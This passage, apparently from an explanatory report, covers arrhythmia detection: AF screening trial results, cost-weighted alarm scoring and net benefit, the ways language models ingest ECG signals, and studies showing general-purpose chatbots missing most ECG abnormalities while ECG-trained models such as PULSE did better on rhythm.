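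At least two cardiologists independently reviewed each newly detected case, so the extra diagnoses were not false alarms. A more likely explanation is that many episodes were too short to matter. Svendsen and colleagues cite a registry study in which stroke risk rose significantly with episodes longer than 23.5 hours, far above their own limit of six minutes. *Atrial fibrillation burden and oral anticoagulation*, a 2026 review, also describes most episodes in LOOP as brief. It cautions that the trial did not compare treatment for short and long episodes, so LOOP does not prove that treating short ones is useless.

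The trial may also have been too small. The researchers had planned for a 35% reduction in strokes and expected usual care to find AF in only 3% of people, but it found four times as many. In an analysis that stopped counting participants once they gave up their recorder early, the reduction in strokes was 25% and just reached significance. This result is less reliable than the main one because people who keep a recorder may differ from those who give it up. A later analysis of the trial, *Severity and Etiology of Incident Stroke in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation*, found no significant reduction in disabling or fatal strokes.

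Other trials leave room for a small benefit. STROKESTOP, a Swedish trial of 28,768 people, combined strokes, clots, serious bleeds and deaths into one outcome. This outcome occurred in 31.9% of the group offered screening and 33% of the control group, a difference that barely reached statistical significance, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Clinical outcomes in systematic screening for atrial fibrillation (STROKESTOP)*. In a British trial of 5,040 older patients, researchers posted ECG patches to half of them to wear for 14 days. The American College of Cardiology's *AMALFI* (2025) calls the resulting gains in AF diagnosis and use of blood thinners modest. Results from SAFER, the largest randomised trial of AF screening, are expected in 2028, according to the NIHR Cambridge Biomedical Research Centre's *Cambridge-led study becomes largest randomised atrial fibrillation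 screening trial ever undertaken* (2025).

High sensitivity to AF is worth less than it appears if the extra cases a detector finds are mostly brief, because evaluations that record AF only as present or absent count a six-minute episode the same as one lasting six months.

### When is a warning worth acting on?

Suppose there is a probability p that a warning is real. Ignoring it risks a miss, which costs C_FN, so the expected cost of ignoring it is p × C_FN. Acting on it risks responding to a false alarm, which costs C_FP, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP. Acting is better when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

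p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or about 17%. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1%.

The wearable detector in the earlier worked example had a PPV of 16%. At a cost ratio of five, the threshold for acting on a flag is one in six, or 16.7%, so the detector's flags would fall just short. At a ratio of ten, the threshold drops to 9% and the flags would be well worth acting on. The PPV is an average, though, and some flags will be more likely to be correct than others. Applying the rule to a single recording requires the detector to give an accurate probability for that recording. A detector that reports 90% confidence in warnings that are correct half the time would lead its users to act too often.

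Each cost is the extra harm an error causes compared with the right decision. C_FN is therefore the harm that acting would have prevented, which may be much less than the arrhythmia's total harm. If a blood thinner does little for people with a few minutes of AF, C_FN is small for missing those minutes, even if some of these people later have strokes.

The threshold also depends on the action being considered. Looking at a patient takes a nurse a few seconds, so even a 1% chance of ventricular fibrillation is worth a look. A 30% chance of AF easily justifies a longer ECG recording, but not years of blood thinners, which place a much greater burden on the patient and so need a higher threshold.

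### A score that counts a miss five times

The best-known attempt to combine both errors in one number for heart alarms comes from a competition run by PhysioNet, a public archive of medical recordings. In *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015*, Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015) asked entrants to write programs that silence false alarms in intensive care without silencing true ones. They collected 1,250 alarms from four hospitals in the United States and Europe. The alarms covered five life-threatening conditions: a stopped heart, an extremely slow heart rate, an extremely fast heart rate, VT, and ventricular fibrillation or the similar rhythm ventricular flutter. At least two experts reviewed each alarm.

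Entrants could develop their programs on 750 of the alarms, and the organisers kept the other 500 hidden for the test. They scored the programs with this formula:

Score = 100 × (TP + TN) ÷ (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

TP is the number of true alarms the program keeps, and TN is the number of false alarms it silences. FP is the number of false alarms it keeps, and FN is the number of true alarms it silences. If the 5 were a 1, the score would equal the accuracy.

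In a hypothetical example, three filters each process the same 1,000 alarms, of which 290 are true, about the same proportion as in the VT alarms that Lehman and colleagues collected. Filter A silences no alarms. Filter B silences 500 false alarms and 10 true ones. Filter C silences 650 false alarms and 60 true ones.

| | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms kept (TP) | 290 | 280 | 230 |
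| False alarms silenced (TN) | 0 | 500 | 650 |
| False alarms kept (FP) | 710 | 210 | 60 |
| True alarms silenced (FN) | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 29% | 78% | 88% |
| Score | 29 | 75 | 71 |

Filter B's score is 100 × 780 ÷ (780 + 210 + 50), or 75. Filter C's is 100 × 880 ÷ (880 + 60 + 300), or 71. Filter C classifies 100 more alarms correctly than Filter B but scores lower because it silences 50 more true alarms.

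In the competition itself, the score and accuracy also ranked two entries differently. In one event, programs could use 30 seconds of recording after the alarm. The winning entry, by Fallet and colleagues, kept 99% of true alarms and silenced 80% of false ones, for a score of 85. An entry by Couto and colleagues kept 88% of true alarms and silenced 92% of false ones, for a score of 78. If the mix of alarms in that event matched the hidden test set as a whole, the winner's accuracy was about 86% and the other entry's about 91%.

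The extra 30 seconds of recording helped most of the leading programs, but at the rate of decline that Stieglis and colleagues measured, a 30-second delay in treatment would lower a patient's chance of surviving ventricular fibrillation by about 3%. Without the extra recording, the best official entry silenced 88% of false alarms but also about 8% of true ones. Each of those true alarms signalled one of five conditions that the organisers had chosen because they are life-threatening.

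Under the formula, a miss lowers the score less than five times as much as a false alarm does, unless the program is nearly perfect. One more false alarm reduces the numerator by one. One more miss does the same and also adds four to the denominator, which matters more when the score is already high. At a score of 75, a miss lowers the score about four times as much as a false alarm.

### Is five the right number?

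Clifford and colleagues say they wanted to penalise the silencing of a life-threatening event especially harshly, but they do not derive the number five from deaths, injuries or nurses' time. It is a convention that has lasted, and Syed and Yasaei (2026) use the same formula in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* to compare programs on the alarms of Lehman and colleagues.

The weight given to a miss relative to a false alarm can change which filter is better. If total harm is the number of false alarms plus a fixed multiple of the number of misses, Filter C is better than Filter B when that multiple is below three and worse when it is above three. If nobody has measured the consequences of the two errors, multiples of three and five are both defensible.

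No single weight could suit every missed alarm, yet the formula counts them all equally. A patient may die if ventricular fibrillation is missed, but missing five ventricular beats in a row, which meets the competition's definition of VT, usually does no harm. In San Francisco, leaving aside the patient with an implanted device, about 7% of true VT alarms were for sustained episodes. If each filter's misses were a random sample of true VT alarms, fewer than one of Filter B's 10 and about four of Filter C's 60 would be sustained episodes.

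The harm from each error also varies between wards and patients. A false alarm is more disruptive when a nurse has to leave another patient to check it than when the nurse is already at the bedside. A missed arrhythmia is worse for a patient with no other monitoring than for one whose blood pressure line has its own alarm. The scoring in PhysioNet's 2019 competition on the early detection of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) partly allowed for such differences. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* describes a score in which the value of a warning depended on how early it came, and a hospital could replace the values with its own.

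False alarms can cause misses through alarm fatigue. Filter B leaves 490 alarms sounding, 210 of them false, while Filter C leaves 290, 60 of them false.

Suppose staff respond in time to every true alarm that Filter C lets through. Filter C would be safer overall only if Filter B's extra false alarms made staff miss more than 50 of Filter B's 280 true alarms, or 18%. That seems unlikely for the most dangerous alarms on an ordinary ward, since the nurses Bonafide and colleagues filmed responded quickly to those. It seems more plausible after days of false alarms from the same bed.

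The competition could not capture this effect because it used no more than three alarms of each type from any patient, at least five minutes apart (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015, *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*). The patient in San Francisco whose monitor raised 5,725 arrhythmia alarms in a month would have contributed at most 15.

Syed and Yasaei try to avoid assigning a weight to a missed arrhythmia. Their program can keep an alarm, silence it or defer it for review, and the user sets a limit on the share of silenced alarms that may be true. With a limit of 5%, the program silenced 74.8% of the false alarms in the standard test set and 1.5% of the true ones. The method is meant to stay within the limit with 95% confidence if the alarms are independent, but several alarms from one recording are not fully independent.

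This kind of limit is easy to misread because it applies to the share of silenced alarms that are true, and the share of all true alarms that are silenced can be much higher. In repeated runs on the whole dataset with a limit of 10%, the program silenced 10,138 alarms, of which 690 were true. Those 690 were 7% of the silenced alarms, which is within the limit, but 16% of all the true alarms. With a limit of 5%, the program silenced 2.4% of the true alarms. Choosing between the two limits still requires deciding how many missed true alarms to accept in exchange for a quieter ward.

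### Net benefit

Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed in 2006, deals with the disagreement over costs by trying a range of them. For each cost ratio, it gives a detector's net benefit:

Net benefit = true positives − false positives × (C_FP ÷ C_FN)

Researchers usually divide the result by the number of patients and start from the threshold probability at which a doctor would act, since this threshold determines how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A doctor who would act on a one-in-six chance implicitly treats a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm.

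At a ratio of five, Filter B has a net benefit of 280 − 210 ÷ 5, or 238 per 1,000 alarms. It is as useful as a perfect filter that kept 238 true alarms and no false ones. The same calculation for other ratios gives:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold for acting | Filter A (silences nothing) | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | −65 | 175 | 200 |
| 3 | 25% | 53 | 210 | 210 |
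| 5 | 17% | 148 | 238 | 218 |
| 50 | 2% | 276 | 276 | 229 |
| 100 | 1% | 283 | 278 | 229 |

Filter B is the best of the three whenever a miss is between 3 and 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so two doctors who put the ratio at 5 and 30 should both choose it. Above 50, leaving every alarm on is better. The ratio for ventricular fibrillation is probably that high, because a miss can mean death and a false alarm means a nurse looks at the patient. A much lower ratio is reasonable for brief runs of VT, so a hospital might sensibly filter VT alarms and leave ventricular fibrillation alarms unfiltered.

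The comparison with Filter A is useful because a filter can have good accuracy or AUROC and still be worse than no filter. But the net benefit depends on the share of alarms that are true, so a hospital needs figures from its own wards. Net benefit also gives every false alarm the same weight, whether it is the first of the day or the two-hundredth, so it leaves out alarm fatigue unless someone measures how many true alarms the staff go on to miss.

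## How does a language model take in a heart signal?

A language model processes its input in units called tokens. In text, a token may be a word, part of a word or a single digit. An ECG machine records hundreds of voltages a second, which software must convert into a form the model can use.

A language model can take in a heart signal in four ways. It can receive the samples as numbers, or the trace as an image, such as a photo of an ECG uploaded to a chatbot. A separate neural network, called an encoder, can process the signal and pass its output to the language model. The language model can also write code or call a measuring program, and work from the results.

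### Samples written out as numbers

A 12-lead ECG that samples each lead 500 times a second (500 Hz) for ten seconds contains 60,000 values (12 × 500 × 10). Four of the leads can be calculated from the other eight, so 40,000 values would be enough. A single monitor lead at 250 Hz produces 21.6 million values a day.

Alnegheimish, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can be zero-shot anomaly detectors for time series?*, describe how to turn time series values into text. Their program subtracts the lowest value from every sample to remove minus signs. It then rounds the results and drops the decimal point, so that 0.2437, 0.3087, 0.002 and 0.462 become "244,309,2,462". OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tended to split long numbers into arbitrary chunks, so for that model the program also puts a space between the digits.

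A value written as three digits and a comma uses about four tokens. At that rate, the 12-lead ECG needs about 240,000 tokens, and a day of one monitor lead needs about 86 million. A model that accepts a million tokens at once could take in only 17 minutes of that lead.

Writing the signal as a list of numbers keeps every voltage in order, to the chosen precision, but the list has no time axis. To measure a PR interval of 160 ms in a signal sampled at 500 Hz, the model has to find two points on the waveform and count the 80 steps between them. *Delving into Large Language Models for Effective Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2025) identifies locating anomalies and following complex patterns over time as the two core weaknesses of language models on such data. Part of its remedy is to give the model the position of each value, which can double the length of the text.

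Shortening the list of values also helps. Zhou and Yu (2024), in *Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?*, found that models did better when a program reduced a series from 1,000 values to 300, despite the lost detail. The same reduction would leave a 500 Hz ECG with one value every 6.7 ms. That is enough to measure heart rate, but too coarse to distinguish a QRS complex of 108 ms from one of 112 ms, which fall on either side of the American societies' limit.

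### The trace drawn as an image

ECG paper normally runs at 25 mm a second, so 10 ms takes up 0.25 mm. A scan at 300 dots per inch has about 12 pixels per millimetre, which makes 10 ms about three pixels wide. That would be enough to measure most intervals if the model received the scan at full size.

An image of a heart trace often doesn't reach the language model at full resolution. For example, a ten-second trace might be about 2,950 pixels wide, but *Harnessing Vision-Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (He, Alnegheimish and Reimherr, 2025) gives the limit for OpenAI's GPT-4o as 2,048. At that width, each pixel covers 4.9 ms. Many of the networks that process images for language models take squares of only 224 or 336 pixels. If software shrinks the whole trace to 224 pixels, each pixel covers 45 ms and a normal QRS complex is two pixels wide. Some systems cut a large image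 into tiles instead of shrinking it, but a chatbot's user usually can't tell how the upload was processed.

Interval measurements are affected most because both ends can be misplaced. At 10 ms per pixel, rounding each end to the nearest pixel can shift it by up to 5 ms, so the interval can be wrong by up to 10 ms. A normal PR interval of 195 ms could therefore be measured as 205 ms, which would indicate first-degree heart block. Correcting for heart rate can enlarge the error. At 90 beats a minute, Bazett's formula turns a 10 ms error in the QT interval into a 12 ms error in the QTc.

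The model also has to get the scale right. German hospitals often print ECGs at 50 mm a second, and a model that reads such a trace as if it ran at 25 mm a second will double every interval and halve the heart rate. A cropped screenshot may show no scale. *CardioBench* (2026), a test of language models on cardiovascular tasks, lists awareness of calibration among the skills that ECG reading requires, along with measuring intervals and comparing leads.

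An image preserves the signal's heights better than its timing. A rise of 0.1 millivolts in the ST segment is 1 mm on standard paper, or 12 pixels in the full-size scan. An image also keeps the overall pattern and the arrangement of the leads, as cardiologists are used to seeing them. However, the usual printout shows only 2.5 seconds of each lead, plus one lead at full length, so it leaves out most of the 60,000 samples.

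### Asking for anomalies or forecasting the signal

Much of the early evidence on giving language models signals as numbers or images comes from data other than heart signals, such as spacecraft sensor readings and web traffic. Alnegheimish and colleagues tested two general methods on 492 of these time series from 11 datasets, without training the models for the task.

One method is to ask the model directly to list the anomalies in a signal. The program did this ten times for each window of 200 or 500 values, then kept the values that were listed in enough of the answers and in enough of the overlapping windows.

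The other method is to have the model forecast the signal, on the theory that an anomaly is hard to predict. The program supplied 140 values, had the model continue the list by five, moved along by one value and repeated the process. Each point therefore received several forecasts, and the program combined them into one, for example by taking the median. With x for the real value and x̂ for the forecast, one version of the error at time t is:

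e(t) = (x(t) − x̂(t))²

The program flagged points where the error was more than four standard deviations from its average in that part of the series.

The researchers scored the methods by F1, which combines PPV and sensitivity into a single number between 0 and 1 and is low if either is low:

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Asking GPT-3.5 | 0.13 |
| Asking Mistral 7B, a small open model | 0.22 |
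| Moving average | 0.46 |
| Forecasting with Mistral 7B | 0.53 |
| ARIMA, a classical statistical method | 0.58 |
| AER, the best neural network built for the task | 0.75 |

Asking the models directly produced many false alarms. Even with Mistral, only 22% of alarms were correct (the PPV). The forecasting method's average of 0.53 overstates its performance, because the best settings were chosen separately for each dataset. The best single setting averaged 0.41, which is worse than the moving-average method.

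Both models are long obsolete, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones. At 250 Hz, 140 values cover 0.56 seconds, less than one heartbeat at 75 beats a minute. A longer window would fix that, but forecasting could still miss a steady run of VT, even with a newer model. The rhythm is so regular that a good forecaster given a few beats will predict the next one, which keeps the error too small for the program to detect the arrhythmia. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption*, warn that highly expressive models risk forecasting the anomalies themselves. A more capable model could therefore be a worse detector if used this way.

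### Do models do better with plots than with numbers?

Zhou and Yu gave four models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the same artificial time series as text and as plots. The models were generally much better at finding anomalies in the plots, but the plots did not help the two commercial models detect changes in frequency. Telling the models to reason step by step made them worse. Zhou and Yu concluded that the models could detect trivial anomalies, but found no evidence that they could understand subtle ones in real data.

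Later work confirms that plots beat bare numbers and shows that much of the gap comes from how the numbers are presented. Seo, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Frequency-Domain Evidence for LLM-Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, repeated the test with newer models. They also tried the method of Park and colleagues, which numbers each value and subtracts the regular repeating cycle. The scores below are a form of F1, out of 100, that gives credit for near misses in time:

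| Input | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Bare numbers | 39 | 45 |
| Plot | 80 | 62 |
| Numbered values, cycle removed | 76 | 73 |
| Numbered values, cycle removed, plus plot | 87 | 80 |
| The same, plus computed frequencies | 92 | 87 |

GPT-4o did better with prepared numbers than with the plot. Preparation matters a great deal. With unprepared numbers, Gemini scored 13 on ordinary F1, while a program that always answered "normal" scored 32.

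Removing the regular cycle from an ECG would be risky. If ventricular tachycardia (VT) fills the whole recording, it is the regular cycle, so the program would remove the arrhythmia it should detect.

Whether a plot helps also depends on the size of the anomaly. *Can Multimodal LLMs Perform Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and two families of open models on series of 400 values. For abnormal trends lasting many values, the average F1 was 27 out of 100 with images and 14 with text. For single outlying points, it was under 3 with images and 6 with text, while conventional detectors averaged 39. An image seems to suit a long abnormal stretch better than a small numerical deviation. On an ECG, it would therefore be more useful for detecting a run of VT than a PR interval 10 ms too long.

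He and colleagues note that plotting a long series in one image squashes the detail, while plotting it in short windows hides the context and uses far more tokens. They estimate that a series of 1,000 values needs around 20 small plots and 20,000 tokens.

Their solution has two stages. A small image network compares each piece of the plot with pieces from the rest of the series and marks the unusual ones. GPT-4o then receives one plot of the whole series with a list of the marked pieces, and confirms, rejects or adds to them. The method scored an average F1 of 0.66 on the 11 datasets that Alnegheimish and colleagues had used, compared with 0.53 for the best network trained on the data.

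The two evaluations are not comparable, since AER scored 0.75 in the 2024 study and only 0.53 in this one, so the new result does not necessarily overturn the earlier finding that dedicated networks were clearly ahead. The new method also did worse than AER on the two datasets with the most anomalies per series, because it assumes that anomalies are rare. That assumption fails when a patient is in AF for the whole recording or has bundle branch block in every beat. No part of the trace then differs from the rest, and the program would need outside knowledge of what a normal ECG looks like to detect the problem.

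### A signal encoder joined to the language model

An encoder turns each piece of a signal into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the piece's shape. Language models also represent words as vectors, so a component called the projector can convert the encoder's vectors into a form the model can process alongside the user's question. In the simplest design, the projector is a single matrix W, which turns the encoder's vector z into Wz.

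Agarwal, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP-LLM*, describe a more elaborate version:

1. A program cuts each lead into short overlapping patches. If each patch lasts 0.2 seconds and a new one starts every 0.1 seconds, ten seconds of one lead gives 99 patches.
2. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, and the system adds labels for its time, its lead and its group of leads.
3. Another component condenses the user's question into a fixed number of vectors. These determine how much weight each patch gets, so a question about rhythm can draw on different patches from a question about a heart attack.
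4. One branch summarises each lead over time, which gives 12 vectors. Another summarises all the leads at each moment, which gives 99.
5. The projector converts these 111 vectors into tokens for the language model.

With these patch lengths, 111 tokens represent 60,000 samples. Agarwal and colleagues report that their system uses, on average, 89% fewer tokens for the ECG than comparable models. PULSE and GEM, by contrast, produce the same tokens for a given ECG regardless of the question.

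Training such a system also takes several steps. Agarwal and colleagues first trained the encoder to fill in hidden parts of ECGs and then froze it. Next they trained the parts that connect it to the language model, and finally they trained those parts and the language model together. They used about 1.2 million pairs of instructions and answers, so a chatbot's user can't add this ability.

An encoder can preserve waveform shapes and timing that an image would blur, but how much it preserves depends on its training objective. The encoder in LEAP-LLM was trained to minimise the squared error of its reconstructions. A P wave of 0.1 millivolts is a tenth as tall as a QRS complex of 1 millivolt, so omitting the P wave adds only a hundredth as much error per sample as omitting the QRS complex. This training therefore does little to make the encoder preserve P waves, which distinguish many rhythms.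 The language model can't check for a missing P wave because it never receives the signal itself.

A language model can take in an ECG without an encoder if the signal is first turned into letters. Han, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Signal, Image, or Symbolic*, divided the voltage range of each ECG into levels labelled with letters, and merged common sequences of letters into single tokens. In their comparison, this symbolic input performed best more often than signals or images passed through encoders. However, the symbolic input had an advantage because it kept at least 500 tokens per recording, while the encoders compressed each recording into one. Converting voltages to letters also loses detail. If an ECG spans 2.6 millivolts, each of 26 letters covers 0.1 millivolts, so a small but important rise in the ST segment may not change the letter.

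### Code and measuring tools

When Alnegheimish and colleagues asked their models to find anomalies without further instructions, some of the answers were standard Python code for anomaly detection. This was a failure because the researchers needed a list of anomalies, but writing such code would be a sensible first step for a chatbot that can run it on the full recording.

The case for doing calculations outside the language model is strong. Seo and colleagues gave a model simple waves and tested whether it could state the main frequency to within 10%. It succeeded 24.5% of the time with numbered values, 23.5% when it also had a plot, and 95.5% with a frequency summary from a standard mathematical routine. The summary practically contains the answer, since the routine is there to do the calculation for the model.

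*Zero-Shot ECG Diagnosis with Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yu, Guo and Sano, 2023) describes an early way to give a language model an ECG as text. Existing software first located the waves and measured their widths and heights. The researchers selected relevant measurements, such as a QRS width of 130 ms, and put them into a prompt with guidance drawn from two ECG textbooks. They then used GPT-3.5 or the open model LLaMA 2 to label each of several kinds of abnormality as present or absent.

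Such software can measure at the full sampling rate, so at 500 Hz it can place each end of an interval to within 2 ms. It leaves out any feature it wasn't designed to measure, such as an odd notch in a QRS complex. It also passes its mistakes to the language model as plain numbers, so a QT interval of 460 ms looks equally exact whether or not the software found the true end of the T wave.

An ECG recorded during atrial fibrillation (AF) has no P waves and therefore no PR interval, but a badly written program may still report one. *ECG-RSI* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits ECGs to create training questions and includes a safeguard against this error. The system changes a PR interval only if it can find the start of both the P wave and the QRS complex, and it measures the trace again afterwards.

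A language model can also write a separate program to detect anomalies. *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) uses this approach to produce compact programs that people can interpret. These programs can then run on millions of samples without calling the language model again. Xu and colleagues use both conventional detectors and plots. One language model agent chooses between them according to the kind of anomaly, and another checks the result.

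All of this requires the digital recording. Han, Duan and colleagues point out that clinics in poorer areas often have ECG machines that can't export one. A program can trace the curve from a photo instead, but the traced signal is limited by the photo's resolution and lacks any seconds the photo doesn't show.

### What continuous monitoring adds

A language model gives one answer for a ten-second ECG, but for a monitor it has to give a new answer every ten seconds, each soon enough to be useful.

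The two-stage method of He and colleagues took about 15 seconds per series. At that speed, a system that processes one 10-second strip at a time would need 90 minutes for each hour of signal, so it would keep falling further behind. Running several copies at once would clear the backlog, but if ventricular fibrillation began at the start of a strip, the alarm would still come 25 seconds later, because the strip takes 10 seconds to record and 15 to process.

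Cost depends heavily on the form of the input. Suppose a model charges $1 per million tokens. For one lead at 250 Hz, the signal alone would cost:

| Input | Tokens per hour | Cost per hour | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 3.6 million | $3.60 | $86 |
| One plot every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens each | 360,000 | $0.36 | $8.64 |
| Encoder, at 100 tokens every ten seconds | 36,000 | $0.04 | $0.86 |

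Instructions and answers would add to this cost, and with an encoder they could easily cost more than the signal. Early methods were far more expensive. Alnegheimish and colleagues paid an average of $1.69 per series of about 3,100 values to ask GPT-3.5 directly. At that rate, an hour of one ECG lead would have cost about $490, largely because the program sent each value several times and requested ten answers per window.

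Memory, battery life and privacy, as well as delay, limit the use of these models on a watch, according to Khan, Nayfeh and colleagues (2026) in *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence*. They suggest that an encoder on the device could detect irregularities as they happen, while a small language model summarises longer trends and considers symptoms. This is much more practical than sending every heartbeat to a chatbot. However, if the language model runs only when the encoder flags something, it can reduce false alarms but can't catch an arrhythmia that the encoder missed.

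The hardest requirement may be memory, because a language model has no record of the previous strip unless a program includes it in the next request. Without that record, an old bundle branch block looks new in every ten-second strip. Sending a baseline strip from the same patient each time would roughly double the tokens for the signal. A line of text with the patient's usual measurements adds very few tokens, but it omits the shape of the beats, which may distinguish the old block from ventricular tachycardia.

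Someone also has to decide when to update the baseline. If it never changes, a new sleeping position that alters the shape of the QRS complex can set off false alarms all night. If the program replaces the baseline every day, it misses slow changes. For example, a QTc that rises by 5 ms a day is 50 ms higher after ten days, but the program only ever compares values 5 ms apart.

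## How often do general-purpose models find the abnormality?

In the most informative tests on ordinary hospital ECGs, general-purpose models missed most abnormalities or flagged normal and abnormal recordings at nearly the same rate. Results were much better in other studies, which usually used textbook images or carefully selected cases. None of these tests included the leading models of late 2026.

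### Seventy ECGs from a German heart ward

*Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Soubh, Rasenack and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison. It tested six chatbots on 12-lead ECGs from 70 consecutive patients admitted to a heart rhythm ward in Göttingen, Germany, in June 2025. The researchers removed the patients' details and the machine's measurements, and saved each ECG as a high-resolution image. In July and August 2025 they uploaded the images to ChatGPT-5 and ChatGPT-4 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 from Google, Copilot from Microsoft, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic.

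The researchers also tried xAI's Grok 4 through another company's platform, but dropped it after that company disclosed that a bug had sent some Grok queries to ChatGPT-4 without any notice to users.

The prompt included the paper speed, an instruction to examine each lead in turn, and nine questions. The first question was about the rhythm, and another was about the type of any conduction block. The other seven were yes-or-no questions about first-degree heart block, a conduction block in the ventricles (a QRS complex wider than 120 ms), a QTc above 450 ms, premature beats from the atria, premature beats from the ventricles, a shifted ST segment that suggests reduced blood flow, and an abnormal overall direction of the impulse through the ventricles (the axis). Two cardiologists read all the ECGs independently, agreed on 97% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion.

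The models found few of the abnormalities:

| Abnormality | ECGs with it | ChatGPT-5 | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 | Copilot | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AF | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First-degree heart block | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ventricular conduction block | 25 | 15 | 21 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 9 |
| Prolonged QTc | 22 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Premature atrial beats | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
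| Premature ventricular beats | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ST segment shift | 14 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abnormal axis | 12 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A model that found none of the nine AF cases probably has a true sensitivity for AF below 30%, though nine cases are too few for a precise estimate. The missed AF is harder to explain than the missed intervals. Shrinking an image can hide a PR interval that is 10 ms too long, but uneven gaps between QRS complexes should remain visible at fairly low resolution. Soubh and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained few labelled ECGs.

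The models seem to do better on conduction blocks, but they raised many false alarms. ChatGPT-4 found 21 of the 25 blocks but also reported a block in 41 of the 45 ECGs that had none. Of the ECGs it flagged, 34% had a block, compared with 36% of all 70, so a flag did not make a block more likely. Copilot raised 31 false alarms, Claude Sonnet 4 raised 24 and ChatGPT-5 raised 11.

ChatGPT-4 was probably not measuring the intervals consistently at any paper speed. Misreading the speed could explain its false alarms by doubling every interval, but it would also make almost all of the PR intervals look prolonged. ChatGPT-4 reported first-degree block, which is diagnosed from a prolonged PR interval, in only six ECGs.

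Copilot typically began to answer after 3 seconds and ChatGPT-4 after 5, while the two Claude models and Gemini took about half a minute. ChatGPT-5 took a median of 276 seconds, and 14 minutes in one case. Such a delay may be acceptable for a routine ECG, but a patient in ventricular fibrillation would need a shock long before the answer arrived. The study can't show whether the models would recognise such an emergency, because none of the 70 ECGs showed advanced heart block or a ventricular arrhythmia more serious than premature beats.

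### Why always giving the commonest answer scored 79%

ChatGPT-5 answered 493 of the 630 questions correctly, or 78%, and the other five models scored between 70% and 75%. Soubh and colleagues found that a program would score 79%, higher than all six models, if it ignored the ECG and always gave the most common answer to each question.

A program that gives the same answers for every ECG scores well because those answers are usually correct. The cardiologists' answer was "sinus rhythm", the heart's normal rhythm, for 57 of the 70 ECGs. It was "no" for 61 on first-degree block, 67 on premature atrial beats, 60 on premature ventricular beats and 56 on the ST segment. With the other four questions included, the program gets 497 answers right, four more than ChatGPT-5. The other five models did significantly worse than the program.

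Some models behaved much like this program. All the models except ChatGPT-5 answered "no" to every question about premature atrial beats, so they were 96% accurate but missed all three cases. Copilot and Claude Sonnet 4 did the same for the ST segment and were 80% accurate. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the rhythm correctly in 81% of the ECGs, the same score it would have got by answering "sinus rhythm" every time.

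Balanced accuracy removes this advantage, since the program would score only 50%. Across all nine questions, the models' balanced accuracy ranged from 50.1% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 61.8% for ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-5 was therefore getting some information from the images, even though its accuracy was no higher than the program's.

On the seven yes-or-no questions, ChatGPT-5 found 31 of the 95 abnormalities and raised 30 false alarms, so about half of its flags were correct. This proportion, the positive predictive value (PPV), is higher on a heart rhythm ward because so many patients there have abnormal ECGs. If each abnormality affected 5% of people instead, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a PPV of only 18%.

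Training on ECGs does not remove the problem. *ECGJev* (2026), which presents a new way to make language models choose between fixed answers, tests two existing ECG-specialised models on a small dataset with few positive cases. Both models defaulted to answering "no", and their F1 scores were 13 to 15 out of 100.

### Two models trained on ECGs

In January 2026, Soubh and colleagues gave the same 70 images to two ECG-specialised language models. PULSE-7B had a balanced accuracy of 64.4%, slightly higher than ChatGPT-5's. ECG-Instruct-Llama-3.2-11B-Vision reached 56.5%.

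Both models are much smaller than the commercial chatbots, so the researchers also tried a short prompt that asked only for a brief cardiology report. This raised PULSE's balanced accuracy to 69.2%. PULSE did particularly well on rhythm, where its scores with the short prompt correspond to finding six of the nine cases of AF, with three false alarms, and eight of the ten ECGs with premature ventricular beats, with one false alarm. No general-purpose model found more than one case of either.

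PULSE did less well on measurements. With the standard prompt, it was significantly worse at identifying first-degree heart block than always giving the most common answer would have been. For conduction blocks, QTc and the ST segment, the best general-purpose model, usually ChatGPT-5, had a higher balanced accuracy than either specialised model. PULSE's training seems to have taught it to recognise irregular rhythms and odd beats, but not to measure intervals well. Soubh and colleagues interpret the results the same way.

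The other specialised model flagged 13 of the 14 ECGs with an ST shift, more than any chatbot, but it also flagged 46 of the 56 without one. A hospital that acted on its flags would send most of its patients for urgent tests.

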